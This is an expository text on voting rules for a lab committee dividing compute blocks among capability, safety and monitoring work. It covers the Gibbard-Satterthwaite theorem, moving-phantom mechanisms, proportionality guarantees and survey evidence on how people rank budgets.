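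Rounding by a random draw keeps the independent markets rule truthful on average for members who want whole numbers of blocks. A share of 0.5 rounds to either 0 or 1, and a whole-number ideal never lies strictly between them, so the average distance from the ideal is the same after the draw as before it. For the member who wants interpretability, the average distance is 3 if they vote honestly and 3.43 if they tell the lie that worked under the quota method. If they vote honestly but interpretability misses out in the draw, their distance is 4. The argument depends on whole-number ideals because, if a member wants 2.5 blocks for a use and its unrounded amount is exactly 2.5, any rounding leaves them half a block away.

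## The Gibbard-Satterthwaite limit on whole-block outcomes

FloorIM and FloorUtil are truthful only if every member's ideal split consists of whole blocks. A member who thinks safety should get 27% of the compute wants 5.4 blocks out of 20, which no whole-block rule can give them. When members want fractions of blocks and there are at least three uses, a version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, an impossibility result about honest voting, applies.

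### A dispute over the last block

Suppose five members are dividing 20 blocks among capability, safety and monitoring. They agree that capability should get at least 12, safety at least 5 and monitoring at least 2, but disagree about which should get the remaining block.

| Members | Ideal split | Preferred use for the last block |
|---|---|---|
| Two | (12.8, 5.1, 2.1) | Capability, with safety and monitoring tied |
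| Two | (12.1, 5.6, 2.3) | Safety, then monitoring, then capability |
| One | (12.3, 5.2, 2.5) | Monitoring, then capability, then safety |

The last column follows from the ℓ1 distance. If a member wants a use to have a fraction f of the last block, giving that use the whole block puts the outcome at a distance of 2(1 − f) from the member's preferred split. Each member therefore prefers that the block go to the use for which they want the largest fraction.

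The lab asks for whole-block ballots, so the members round their ideals to (13, 5, 2), (12, 6, 2) and (12, 5, 3). Under FloorUtil, capability's thirteenth block and safety's sixth tie with two votes each. FloorUtil funds lower-numbered blocks first, so safety gets its sixth block and the result is (12, 6, 2). The ideal of the fifth member, who voted for monitoring, is 1.6 away from this result. If this member reports (13, 5, 2) instead, capability gets its thirteenth block by three votes to two, and the distance falls to 1.4.

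A voter does the same thing in an ordinary election when they give up on a candidate who can't win and vote for whichever they prefer of the two who can. If the fifth member's ideal had been exactly (12, 5, 3), they would have gained nothing by lying, because (12, 6, 2) and (13, 5, 2) are both at a distance of 2 from it.

### The theorem and its extension

The philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that this kind of problem is nearly universal. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, gives a precise statement of the theorem. Take any rule that picks a single winner from ranked ballots without using chance. At least one of the following is true:

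- Some voter can, in some situation, get a better result by misreporting their ranking.
- The rule is dictatorial, so one particular voter always gets their favourite among the possible outcomes.
- No more than two outcomes can ever win.

The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem applies only when there are at least three possible outcomes, since majority voting between two is truthful. It also assumes that voters may hold any ranking of the outcomes. Members who judge splits by ℓ1 distance can hold only some rankings. For example, a member whose ideal is (20, 0, 0) would not rank (0, 20, 0) second and (19, 1, 0) last. Restricting the possible rankings gives voters fewer ways to gain by lying, so the theorem doesn't by itself rule out a truthful compute vote.

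Schmidt-Kraepelin and colleagues proved that ℓ1 preferences are still varied enough for a similar result. Suppose that

- members may submit fractional ballots,
- the rule always returns whole blocks,
- every whole-block split is the result for some set of ballots, and
- there are at least three uses.

Every truthful rule is then dictatorial. It always chooses the whole-block split closest to one fixed member's ballot, or one of the closest if several tie.

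The limit comes from combining fractional ballots with whole-block outcomes. With three or more uses, the possibilities are:

| Ballots | Outcome | Truthful rules |
|---|---|---|
| Fractional | Fractional | Include all moving-phantom mechanisms |
| Whole blocks | Fractional | Include all moving-phantom mechanisms |
| Whole blocks | Whole blocks | Include FloorIM and FloorUtil |
| Fractional | Whole blocks | Only dictatorial ones, if every split is reachable |

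Rounding the outcome of a compute vote to whole blocks leaves only dictatorial rules truthful, as in many other voting problems, unless the members' ideal splits are also in whole blocks.

### How neighbouring splits produce a dictator

The proof uses a condition from *Dictatorial Domains* (Aswal, Chatterji and Sen, 1999 working paper, published in a journal in 2003). They call two outcomes connected if a voter could rank either one first and the other second. The possible rankings are linked if we can list all the outcomes so that the second is connected to the first, and every later one to at least two before it. Aswal and colleagues proved that if there are at least three outcomes and the rankings are linked, every truthful rule that respects unanimous first choices is dictatorial.

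Two whole-block splits are connected if they are neighbours, meaning that moving one block from one use to another turns the first split into the second. For example, a member whose ideal is (12.33, 5.67, 2), a third of the way from (12, 6, 2) to (13, 5, 2), is 0.67 from the first split, 1.33 from the second and at least 2 from every other whole-block split. This member ranks (12, 6, 2) first and (13, 5, 2) second. A member whose ideal is two thirds of the way along ranks the same two splits in the opposite order.

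With three uses, we can then build the list by adding neighbours. If the lab has only 2 blocks, there are six possible splits:

| Split added to the list | Neighbours already on it |
|---|---|
| (2, 0, 0) | None |
| (1, 0, 1) | (2, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 0) | (2, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 1) |
| (0, 1, 1) | (1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0) |
| (0, 2, 0) | (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1) |
| (0, 0, 2) | (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) |

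Schmidt-Kraepelin and colleagues give a similar construction for any number of blocks and three or more uses. They had to adapt the theorem slightly because members who judge splits by distance have many ties further down their rankings. The proof still works as long as the first two places have no ties.

The first three splits on such a list are all connected to each other, and this triangle produces the dictator. The last-block dispute contains one too. Call its three outcomes C, S and M, after the use that gets the block, and suppose that only two members vote. A truthful rule that can produce every outcome must choose a split that both members put first. The argument then goes as follows:

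1. Fix a ballot for the first member with C on top, and list which of the three outcomes the second member can bring about. C is on the list, because the second member can also put C first.
2. Suppose M is on the list too, but S isn't. Let the first member rank the outcomes C, S, M and the second rank them S, M, C. The second member can't get S, so the result is M, which the first member likes least.
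3. The first member could have claimed to like S best. Both ballots would then have had S on top, and S would have won. The first member prefers S to M, so the rule isn't truthful. The same argument applies if S is on the list and M isn't.
4. The list therefore contains either C alone, in which case the first member decides, or all three outcomes, in which case the second member decides.

(Step 2 assumes that the list depends only on the first member's top choice. Otherwise the first member could sometimes gain by submitting a different ballot with the same top choice.)

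Aswal and colleagues then show that the same member decides the outcome regardless of the first member's top choice. They extend this member's control to the remaining outcomes one at a time, using the two connections that each new outcome has to earlier ones. They then show that the two-voter result holds for any number of voters.

Dictatorship can follow even when voters' possible rankings are limited to a small set. Aswal and colleagues construct a linked set with only 4M − 6 rankings, where M is the number of outcomes. Dividing 20 blocks among three uses gives 231 outcomes, so 918 suitably chosen rankings would be enough for dictatorship. Pramanik (2015) later proved that a weaker form of connection also leads to dictatorship.

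If all ideals are whole-block splits, the proof fails at step 2. A member whose ideal is (13, 5, 2) is 2 away from both (12, 6, 2) and (12, 5, 3), so they can't prefer S to M. Any whole-block ideal leaves all its neighbouring splits tied for second place. With three or more uses there are at least two neighbours, so no two splits are connected.

Elections with restrictions on who can win show the same pattern. Aswal and colleagues consider a club whose members may admit any group of candidates, including none, and whose views of each candidate don't depend on who else gets in. A separate majority vote on each candidate is then truthful. But if the club must admit at least one person, only dictatorial rules are truthful, provided that every remaining result is possible and there are at least two candidates. A voter who wants nobody admitted can no longer have that result and, among the remaining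 results, may rank any two single candidates first and second. A compute committee faces a similar problem when the lab can't deliver its members' ideal splits.

### Why two uses are exempt

With two uses, the lab can round each member's ideal split to the nearest whole block and take the median. This rule is truthful even for members whose ideal split includes a fraction of a block. It isn't dictatorial, and it can produce every whole-block split, since the members get any split they all vote for.

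The possible outcomes now lie on a line, from 0 safety blocks to 20. The outcome 7 is connected to 6 and 8, but 6 and 8 aren't connected to each other, because anyone who ranks one of them first ranks 7 above the other. No three outcomes are all connected to one another, so the rankings aren't linked. Aswal and colleagues give single-peaked preferences as an example of rankings that aren't linked.

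Schmidt-Kraepelin and colleagues' May 2025 preprint gives the condition for their theorem as (m − 1)b ≥ 2, where m is the number of uses and b the number of blocks. This wrongly includes votes on two uses with two or more blocks. The condition guarantees at least three outcomes, but the preprint's list of neighbouring splits needs a third use at its second step. The version published later that year in the proceedings of IJCAI, an AI conference, correctly requires m ≥ 3. The two versions agree for three or more uses.

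A lab with three uses can also get the benefits of a line by giving up some outcomes. Suppose capability work needs one block of monitoring for every five blocks of training. The lab could offer only these four splits, with capability first, safety second and monitoring third:

(15, 2, 3), (10, 8, 2), (5, 14, 1), (0, 20, 0)

Each step along the list moves the same numbers of blocks, so the splits lie on a straight line. Whatever fractional split a member wants, the distance between it and the options can't rise and then fall along the list. The lab can ask each member for their favourite option and take the median. This rule is truthful, but members can't use it to choose a split with more monitoring and the same amount of safety research. That limit gives whoever writes the list more power over the result.

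### Whole-block ballots don't change what members want

A lab cannot avoid the theorem by using a form that accepts only whole numbers. FloorIM and FloorUtil use such ballots and are truthful in the model, where the ideals are whole numbers too. On a real committee, the fifth member still wants 2.5 blocks for monitoring, and no single whole-block ballot is always best for them, because the best one depends on how the other four vote. It is (13, 5, 2) if two colleagues back capability and two back safety, but (12, 5, 3) if two back monitoring and two back capability.

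A dominant strategy is a ballot that serves a member at least as well as any other, whatever colleagues do. The revelation principle, an argument from economics, shows that no design of the ballot form can give every member a dominant strategy. Suppose a rule with whole-block ballots did so, whatever fractional split each member wanted. The lab could then write a program that asks members for their ideal fractional splits, fills in each member's dominant ballot and applies the old rule. No member could gain by lying to the program, since it already submits the member's best ballot.

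The lab would then have a truthful rule that takes fractional ballots and returns whole blocks. This new rule could produce every split the old one could. Suppose some set of ballots gave (12, 5, 3) under the old rule, and we replace them one at a time with the dominant ballots of members who want exactly (12, 5, 3). The result can't change, because each replacement must serve its member at least as well as the ballot it replaces. So if the old rule could produce every split and there are at least three uses, the new rule is dictatorial. A similar replacement argument shows that the dictator could already force their favourite outcome under the old rule.

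Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, had already proved a result of this kind for people who may have any preferences. It covers every procedure in which people's actions determine the outcome, so grades, points and several rounds of voting don't avoid the problem either.

### Rules that use chance

By drawing lots, a lab can treat members equally and keep voting truthful even when members want fractions of a block. The simplest method is to draw one ballot at random and adopt the whole-block split closest to it. A member's ballot matters only if the lab draws it, so members do best by voting honestly. In the last-block dispute, capability and safety would each have a 40% chance of getting the block, and monitoring would have a 20% chance.

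The method is much less attractive when members' preferences differ by more than one block. If five members want 2, 2, 4, 8 and 16 safety blocks, the average result is 6.4, the mean of their ballots. But the lab would have a two in five chance of getting 2 safety blocks for the whole quarter and a one in five chance of getting 16.

In his 1977 paper, Gibbard showed that if voters may have any ranking, truthful rules that use chance aren't much better than this. Each amounts to a random draw among simpler rules, in which either only one voter's ballot counts or only two outcomes can win. If there are three or more outcomes and the rule must never pick one that everyone ranks below some other, it must draw a dictator at random, though some voters may have a better chance of being drawn than others.

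Compute votes may allow something better than drawing a dictator at random, because ℓ1 preferences exclude many rankings. In *Random dictatorship domains*, Chatterji, Sen and Zeng (2014) found sets of rankings for which every truthful rule without chance is dictatorial, but some truthful rules with chance treat voters equally and do more than draw a dictator. They add that linked rankings need substantial extra conditions before drawing a dictator becomes the only option. Their results apply to constrained elections like the club's, but whether a committee dividing whole blocks could use a better lottery is still open.

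### How much a lie can gain

The theorem shows that some member can sometimes gain by lying, but the gain may be tiny. Schmidt-Kraepelin and colleagues limit the gain for a simple procedure in which the lab rounds each fractional ballot to the nearest whole-block split, then applies a truthful whole-block rule such as FloorIM. By misreporting, a member can bring the result closer to their ideal by at most m in ℓ1 distance, where m is the number of uses.

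To see why, let p be a member's ideal and r the nearest whole-block split. An honest ballot produces the result a, and a false one produces a′. FloorIM is truthful for someone whose ideal is r, so d(r, a) ≤ d(r, a′). The distance between two splits is never more than the distance by way of a third, so

d(p, a) ≤ d(p, r) + d(r, a) ≤ d(p, r) + d(r, a′) ≤ 2d(p, r) + d(p, a′).

The lie therefore gains at most 2d(p, r), twice the distance that rounding moves the member's own ballot. The nearest whole-block split is at most m/2 away, which gives the limit of m. With exactly three uses, it is at most 4/3 away, which lowers the limit to 8/3. In the last-block dispute, the fifth member's ideal is 1 away from (12, 5, 3), so they could have gained at most 2, and they gained 0.2. A member whose ideal is (12.1, 4.9, 3) could gain at most 0.4.

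The limit doesn't depend on the number of blocks, while the largest possible distance between two splits is 2b and grows with it.

| Uses | Blocks | Limit on the gain from a lie | Largest possible distance | Limit as a share of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 12 | 25% |
| 3 | 20 | 3 | 40 | 7.5% |
| 5 | 20 | 5 | 40 | 12.5% |
| 3 | 144 | 3 | 288 | 1.0% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 3 | 2,000 | 0.15% |

The mean doesn't improve in this way. When the member who wanted 8 of the 20 blocks to go to safety voted for 16, the result came 3.2 blocks closer to what they wanted. If the lab had divided the same compute into 1,000 blocks, the same lie would have brought the result 160 blocks closer, which is still 16% of the compute.

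An ℓ1 distance of 3 corresponds to moving 1.5 blocks. With 20 blocks, safety might receive only one or two, so a lie that moves 1.5 blocks could still matter a great deal to the safety researchers. With 1,000 blocks, a 6% share for safety is 60 blocks, and 1.5 blocks is a fortieth of that. To gain even this much, a member would also need to know quite precisely how colleagues were voting. For a lab that can allocate compute in a thousand or more units among a handful of uses, the theorem is not a practical reason to avoid FloorIM.

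Block size is a serious concern when the lab physically can't make the blocks small. If it has to assign a campus with a third of its compute as one unit, it has roughly three blocks, and a limit of 3 out of a possible 6 offers little protection. The lab might be able to divide the campus by time instead, for example by giving it to capability for nine weeks of the quarter and to safety for four. If the teams can use compute this way, the lab can adopt a fractional outcome, and moving-phantom mechanisms are truthful again for members who want fractions. If a training run needs the campus for the entire quarter, the lab can narrow the question to two uses and take a majority vote. Members might still vote strategically on the campus if they expect the result to affect a later vote on the remaining compute.

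## Minority shares and total satisfaction under truthful rules

Under a truthful rule, no member loses by voting honestly, but a minority may still get nothing. Freeman and colleagues describe a vote in which 100 people want the whole budget for one use and 99 want it for another. Suppose a lab's 100 capability researchers and 99 safety researchers vote this way on 20 blocks of compute. The utilitarian rule gives capability all 20. If two capability researchers leave, it gives safety all 20. A rule that divides the blocks in proportion to headcount gives safety 9.95 blocks before they leave and 10.05 afterwards.

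The utilitarian rule has the smallest total ℓ1 distance, so the near-even split must do worse by that measure, but here the loss is tiny. Total overlap, the number of blocks that went where each voter wanted them, summed over all voters, is 100 × 20 = 2,000 under the utilitarian rule and about 1,990 under the near-even split. The near-even split lowers the total by about half a percent and gives 99 people almost half of what they wanted instead of nothing.

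### Single-minded proportionality

Single-minded proportionality requires a split by headcount whenever every voter is single-minded, wanting the whole budget for one use. The independent markets rule satisfies it, but the utilitarian rule doesn't. Whole blocks can't always match these shares exactly, so Schmidt-Kraepelin and colleagues define single-minded quota-proportionality, which requires only that each use get its share rounded up or down. In the vote of 100 against 99, safety must get 9 or 10 of the 20 blocks. FloorIM always meets this condition. As its phantoms rise, every use reaches its rounded-down share before any use exceeds its exact share, and the phantoms then stop at the rounded-up shares. Rounding the phantoms up instead of down would break the condition. If three of six members want all 4 blocks for capability and the other three each want them for a different use, every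 use immediately gets one block, so capability gets 1 block when its share is 2.

Freeman and colleagues concede that single-minded proportionality is fairly weak, because it applies only if every voter wants all the compute to go to a single use. Most members of a real committee probably want some compute for several uses, and the definition then requires nothing of the voting rule.

In an example from Schmidt-Kraepelin and colleagues, two members divide 2 blocks among four uses, and their ideals are (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). A fair result would give one block to a use the first member wants and one to a use the second member wants. FloorIM, with the uses in that order, returns (1, 1, 0, 0), so the second member gets nothing.

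No whole-block moving-phantom mechanism can avoid this problem, because it processes the ballots for each use separately. Here every use has one ballot for 1 block and one for 0, and the result can't depend on which ballots came from the same member. The mechanism must therefore return the same result here as when the ideals are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 1), or (1, 0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1, 0). Whatever that result is, both blocks go to one member's uses in at least one of the three cases.

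### Blocks as committee seats

Stronger guarantees come from elections that fill several seats at once. Schmidt-Kraepelin and colleagues treat blocks as candidates, as in the vote count for FloorUtil, and the b funded blocks as a committee with b seats. A member's overlap with the outcome is then the number of winners they voted for.

If n voters fill b seats, a group of n/b voters is large enough to deserve one. Justified representation (JR) applies this idea to cohesive groups, which have at least n/b members who all want some compute for the same use. For every cohesive group, JR requires that some compute go to a use that at least one member wants. With 1,000 staff and 20 blocks of compute, any 50 people who all want interpretability work form a cohesive group. JR is a weak requirement, since a single capability block satisfies it for this group if just one of the 50 also wants some capability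 work.

Even so, Schmidt-Kraepelin and colleagues prove that no rule with whole-block ballots and outcomes can be both anonymous and truthful and also guarantee JR. They found the conflict by computer for three members, four uses and three blocks. Each member can cast 20 different ballots, which makes 1,540 combinations if it doesn't matter who cast which. They wrote the three requirements as one logical formula and used a SAT solver, a program that checks whether a formula can be made true, to show that this one can't. They also extracted a proof that a person can check, but it goes through 45 sets of ballots and applies truthfulness 203 times.

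A stronger condition, EJR+, has a much shorter proof. An outcome violates EJR+ if, for some group large enough for ℓ blocks (at least ℓn/b voters), there is a use that every member wants to get more than it does, and each member's overlap with the outcome is less than ℓ blocks. In the vote of 100 against 99, there are enough safety researchers for 9 blocks, so the utilitarian result violates EJR+.

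Schmidt-Kraepelin and colleagues prove that no truthful, range-respecting rule can satisfy EJR+. A rule is range-respecting if it gives each use an amount between the lowest and highest that members propose for it. If three members divide three blocks among capability, monitoring, testing and interpretability, each member is entitled to one block.

1. The ideals are (1, 2, 0, 0), (1, 0, 2, 0) and (1, 0, 0, 2). Everyone wants exactly 1 block for capability, so a range-respecting rule must give it 1. That leaves 2 blocks for three safety uses, and at least one of them gets nothing. Say it is monitoring. The first member is then at a distance of 4 from the result.
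2. The first member reports (0, 3, 0, 0) instead. EJR+ now requires at least 1 block for monitoring, because otherwise this ballot has no overlap with the result.
3. Capability must get a block too. If it didn't, either one of the other two members would have no overlap at all, or each would have exactly 1 block, for testing and interpretability. In the second case the pair is entitled to 2 blocks, each has only 1, and both want more for capability.
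4. Monitoring and capability therefore both get at least 1 block. The first member's distance falls from 4 to at most 2, so the lie pays.

Both proofs involve four uses of compute, so they don't apply to a vote between safety and capability alone. With only those two uses, the uniform phantom rule, rounded to whole blocks, is truthful and satisfies even EJR+. Under this rule, a group can secure its share of the budget for a use, up to the amount that all its members want. So if all members of a group entitled to ℓ blocks still want more for safety, safety already has at least ℓ.

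### Proportional or Pareto optimal

The independent markets rule sometimes chooses a division that could be improved for one member without hurting the others, which might make members less willing to accept a modest guarantee for minorities. Suppose three members divide 12 blocks, which the lab can split into fractions, among capability, safety and monitoring. Their ideals are (12, 0, 0), (0, 12, 0) and (0, 9, 3), and the rule returns (3, 6, 3). Moving the 3 monitoring blocks to safety would halve the second member's distance from the result, from 12 to 6. The first member would be no worse off because they care only about capability. Nor would the third, who would lose 3 blocks they wanted in monitoring but gain 3 they wanted in safety.

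Freeman and colleagues found that the utilitarian rule is the only Pareto optimal moving-phantom mechanism. Brandt and colleagues then proved that when voters judge splits by ℓ1 distance and there are at least three voters and three uses, no rule in or outside that class is truthful, Pareto optimal and single-minded proportional. Both minimums are necessary, because uniform phantoms have all three properties with two uses, and some moving-phantom mechanisms have them with two voters.

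The proof assumes that such a rule exists and compares the outcomes it must give for related sets of ballots. For example, with 12 divisible blocks again, the ideals could be (12, 0, 0), (0, 12, 0) and (0, 6, 6).

- If the third member asked only for monitoring, proportionality would give (4, 4, 4), which is 8 away from their ideal. An honest ballot must do at least as well, so capability gets at most 4 blocks and monitoring at least 2.
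- Safety must get at least 6, because otherwise the lab could move compute from monitoring to safety, which would help the second member without hurting the others.
- If the third member's ideal were (0, 9, 3), the three properties would force the result (4, 8, 0), at a distance of 8. A member with that ideal must not gain by reporting (0, 6, 6). Among the splits that are still possible, only (4, 6, 2) is far enough from (0, 9, 3).

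So these ballots give (4, 6, 2). The ballots (6, 6, 0), (0, 12, 0) and (0, 0, 12) give (2, 6, 4) by the same argument with capability and monitoring exchanged.

Now let the ideals be (6, 6, 0), (0, 12, 0) and (0, 6, 6). The first member could get (4, 6, 2) by asking only for capability. This is 4 away from their ideal, so an honest ballot must give capability at least 4 blocks. The third member could get (2, 6, 4) by asking only for monitoring, so their honest ballot must give capability at most 2 blocks, and no split can meet both conditions.

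### The price of proportionality

A lab that gives up Pareto optimality to protect minorities will want to know how much total satisfaction it might lose. Cembrano and colleagues divide the largest possible total overlap by the total overlap under a proportional rule. The price of proportionality is the worst value of this ratio under the best single-minded proportional rule. For n voters it is

max over ℓ from 1 to n of nℓ / (n + ℓ(ℓ − 1)).

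Here ℓ is the size of a bloc that wants all the compute for one use, while every other voter wants it all for a use of their own. For a committee of five, the ratio of the highest possible total overlap to the total under a proportional rule is largest at ℓ = 2, where it is 10/7, or about 1.43. With 20 blocks of compute, the proportional rule returns (8, 4, 4, 4), and the total overlap is 2 × 8 + 3 × 4 = 28. Giving all 20 blocks to the pair's use would raise it to 40. The largest ratio grows roughly with the square root of the number of voters and reaches about 5.3 for 100 voters.

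If the number of uses m is fixed but the number of voters isn't, the price is (√m + 1)/2.

| Uses | Price of proportionality | Least share of the best total overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.21 | 83% |
| 3 | 1.37 | 73% |
| 4 | 1.50 | 67% |

Both limits apply at once, so for a committee of five, the highest possible total overlap is never more than 1.43 times the total under the proportional rule, however many uses are on the ballot. In a two-way vote, the worst case is when about 71% of voters want all the compute to go to capability and 29% want it all to go to safety. Proportionality then reduces the total overlap by about a sixth, which seems a moderate loss for giving more than a quarter of the voters some of what they want.

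The ratio can look far worse if the lab adds up ℓ1 distances instead of overlaps. Suppose four members want all 20 blocks for capability and the fifth wants 19 for capability and 1 for safety. Uniform phantoms choose the fifth member's division. The total distance is then 8, compared with 2 if all 20 blocks went to capability, while the total overlap is 96 instead of 99. Cembrano and colleagues prefer overlap because a ratio of distances can become very large when the best total is close to zero.

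### UtilProp

Cembrano and colleagues also give a truthful rule, UtilProp, whose loss in total satisfaction never exceeds this bound. It moves the phantoms one after another, as the utilitarian rule does, but stops each at its uniform position. With five members and 20 blocks, the first five phantoms rise in turn to 20, 16, 12, 8 and 4, and the sixth stays at zero.

For every possible set of ballots, UtilProp achieves at least as much total overlap as any other single-minded proportional moving-phantom mechanism, because raising the high phantoms and lowering the low ones shifts compute from blocks with few supporters to blocks with many. Likewise, the Ladder mechanism always achieves at least as much overlap as independent markets, and so does Piecewise Uniform, a rule from *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals with Proportionality Guarantees* that spreads out the upper half of the phantoms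 before the lower half. Neither Ladder nor Piecewise Uniform always beats the other.

But more total overlap can mean less for a minority. Suppose three of the five members want 10 blocks for capability and 10 for serving customers, while the other two, both safety researchers, want all 20 for safety.

| Rule | Capability | Customers | Safety | Total overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 10 | 10 | 0 | 60 |
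| UtilProp | 10 | 10 | 0 | 60 |
| Ladder, Piecewise Uniform | 8 | 8 | 4 | 56 |
| Independent markets | 7.5 | 7.5 | 5 | 55 |
| Mean (not truthful) | 6 | 6 | 8 | 52 |

UtilProp gives nothing to two of the committee's five members. This doesn't violate single-minded proportionality, because the other three members aren't single-minded. If those three had wanted all 20 blocks for capability, UtilProp would have given 8 to safety.

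Freeman and Schmidt-Kraepelin considered moving the phantoms this way in 2023 and rejected it. They noted that with three uses and an odd number of voters, it can leave a use short of the mean by 1/2 − 1/(2n) of the budget. For five voters that is 40% of the budget, which in this example is all 8 of safety's blocks. A lab worried about a safety minority should therefore be wary of choosing UtilProp for its high total.

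### Distance from the mean

A limit on the distance from the mean protects minorities whatever the ballots are, unlike single-minded proportionality. *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals with Proportionality Guarantees* introduced this measure. It showed that, with three uses, Piecewise Uniform stays within an ℓ1 distance of about two thirds of the budget, while the worst-case distance for independent markets is at least 0.6862 of the budget. Freeman and Schmidt-Kraepelin proved a limit of exactly two thirds for the Ladder mechanism. On a budget of 20 blocks, this means that at most 6.7 blocks go to a different use than under the mean, since ℓ1 distance counts each moved block twice.

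*Truthful Budget Aggregation* shows that when a budget is divided among m uses, no truthful, anonymous, neutral and continuous rule can guarantee a limit below (m − 1)/m of the budget, which is two thirds for three uses.

For a safety team, the shortfall in its own use may matter more than the total distance. Under the Ladder mechanism, a use's share can exceed its mean by at most a quarter of the budget and fall below it by at most 1/2 − 1/(2m) of the budget, where m is the number of uses. With three uses and 20 blocks, a use gets at most 5 blocks more than its mean or 6.7 fewer. No moving-phantom mechanism can guarantee a smaller maximum shortfall for every number of voters.

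Independent markets can leave a use much further below its mean when a few voters spread their ballots over many uses. Suppose four members want all 20 blocks for capability, and the fifth wants to divide them equally among several kinds of safety work. The mean gives capability 16 blocks however many kinds there are. The table shows what capability gets under three truthful rules.

| Kinds of safety work on the ballot | Independent markets | Ladder | UtilProp |
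|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 2 | 13.3 | 14.7 | 16 |
| 3 | 11.4 | 14 | 16 |
| 5 | 8.9 | 13.3 | 16 |

With five kinds of safety work on the ballot, a fifth of the members direct more than half the compute under independent markets without lying. A limit on how much any one use can gain doesn't prevent this, because each kind of safety work gets only 2.2 blocks. The majority in the previous example benefited in the same way, when three fifths of the members got three quarters of the compute under independent markets by dividing their ballots between capability and customers.

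### Giving each member a share to spend

A different approach is to let each member control an equal part of the budget. Cembrano and colleagues call an outcome decomposable if the lab can assign each member b/n of the funded blocks so that none of a member's blocks go to a use that gets more than that member wanted. With five members and 20 blocks, each member is assigned 4. If two safety researchers want everything to go to safety, all 8 of their blocks must go there, so safety gets at least 8 blocks whatever the others want.

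Their GreedyDecomp rule always finds a decomposable outcome. It allocates the most widely supported blocks of compute first, and takes each block from the shares of the members who want the most compute for that use and still have some left. For the committee with two safety researchers, it returns (6, 6, 8), the same as the mean. Its worst-case loss of total overlap is no greater than UtilProp's. Finding the decomposable outcome with the highest total overlap is NP-hard, so no fast method is likely to exist, but GreedyDecomp always achieves more than half of that total.

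However, no decomposable rule that treats all uses alike is truthful. Cembrano and colleagues prove this with two members and three uses. Suppose the budget is 24 divisible blocks and the members' ideals are (12, 12, 0) and (8, 8, 8). Each member has 12 blocks to contribute, and the first two uses must get equal amounts because each member wants the same amount for both. If those uses got more than 8 each, the second member could contribute only to the third use and would have to put 12 blocks into it, which is more than they want. If they got less than 8 each, the third use would get more than either member wants, and neither could contribute to it. The result is therefore (8, 8, 8).

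The first member now reports (10, 7, 7). By the same reasoning, the result must be (10, 7, 7), which is 14 away from their true ideal instead of 16. The rule by Bei and colleagues is both decomposable and truthful, which is possible because it doesn't treat the uses alike.

Brandt and colleagues adapt another condition, core fair share, from game theory. A division violates it if some group could take its proportional part of the budget, spend it as it likes, and make at least one member better off and none worse off, however badly the rest was spent. For example, two safety researchers who get 5 blocks under independent markets could secure 8 this way. Under ℓ1 distance, core fair share implies both Pareto optimality and single-minded proportionality, so no truthful rule can guarantee it either when there are at least three uses and three voters.

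A lab can give a minority more influence by giving extra weight to the minority's ballots. Cembrano and colleagues show that moving-phantom mechanisms stay truthful if each voter has a fixed whole-number weight. If the ballots of the two safety researchers count double, the independent markets mechanism gives safety 8 blocks instead of 5. The vote is then no longer anonymous, in the sense of treating all voters alike, and the lab has to decide in advance whose ballots count for more.

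## Whether voters' preferences fit the model

With three or more uses of compute, moving-phantom mechanisms are truthful for members who judge every outcome by its ℓ1 distance from their ideal split. Suppose a member would like 12 blocks for capability, 6 for safety and 2 for monitoring. The splits (14, 6, 0), (10, 8, 2) and (12, 4, 4) are all at a distance of 4 from that ideal, so under this model the member likes them equally. But (14, 6, 0) leaves no compute for monitoring, (10, 8, 2) gives the safety researchers a third more compute than the member wanted, and (12, 4, 4) gives them a third less.

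The measure treats a missing block and a surplus one as equally bad, gives every use the same weight, and assumes that the value of a block for one use doesn't depend on what the others receive. Brandt and colleagues object with the example of a conference where three countries share the speaking time. The measure implies that someone who would give them 10%, 40% and 50% should be fairly happy with 0%, 45% and 55%, even though the first country never gets to speak.

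Truthfulness depends only on how members rank the outcomes. A member who minds a distance of 8 four times as much as a distance of 4 still ranks all splits by ℓ1 distance, so this departure from the model doesn't affect truthfulness. But a member who gives different uses of compute different weights may rank the splits differently.

### How people rank budgets

Amster, Akirav and colleagues (2025), in *How Do People Evaluate Non-Ideal Budgets?*, asked members of an Israeli online panel for their ideal split of a public budget, usually among government ministries. The participants then chose between pairs of other splits. Ten of the polls, each with four ministries and ten questions, compared two measures of dissatisfaction using pairs that the measures ranked in opposite orders. Three of the polls compared ℓ1 distance with these alternatives:

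- ℓ2 distance squares the gaps before adding them, so one large gap counts for more than several small ones.
- KL divergence, a measure from statistics, grows without limit as the funding for something the voter wants approaches zero.
- The smallest ratio looks only at the ministry that gets the smallest fraction of what the voter wanted for it.

| ℓ1 distance compared with | Participants | Always chose as ℓ1 predicts | Always chose as the alternative predicts |
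|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 distance | 64 | 2 | 22 |
| KL divergence | 68 | 1 | 13 |
| Smallest ratio | 68 | 22 | 4 |

Most participants' choices did not fit either measure perfectly. These polls provide little evidence of how often ℓ1 distance predicts ordinary choices, because the researchers picked the pairs on which the measures disagreed most.

Other polls tested the symmetry that ℓ1 distance requires. One participant, whose ideal was (30, 30, 40), preferred (66, 5, 29) to (6, 60, 34), but reversed that preference when the same differences from the ideal applied to different ministries. Only 8 of 73 people were fully consistent with treating all ministries alike, and only 3 of 61 with treating increases and cuts alike. The size of the ministries' budgets doesn't fully explain the unequal treatment of ministries, because among 31 people who wanted equal amounts for two ministries, 13 favoured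 the same one in every question.

Participants met a weaker condition much more often. Preferences are star-shaped if moving an outcome in a straight line towards a voter's ideal always makes it better for that voter. Three quarters of participants met this condition in at least nine of ten questions. In a similar test, which moved money from a ministry with too much to one with too little, 91% did.

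Each poll kept only a few dozen people, and the paper's abstract and methods section give different totals for the responses that passed the attention checks (1,778 or 3,239). Answers also varied with the setting. In polls comparing KL divergence with ℓ2 distance, most consistent participants followed KL for a national budget but ℓ2 for a city's. Nobody has run such polls on AI researchers dividing compute, who might reason differently from the public. One author of a paper that assumes ℓ1 distance took the poll comparing ℓ1 with the smallest ratio, and answered exactly as ℓ1 predicts.

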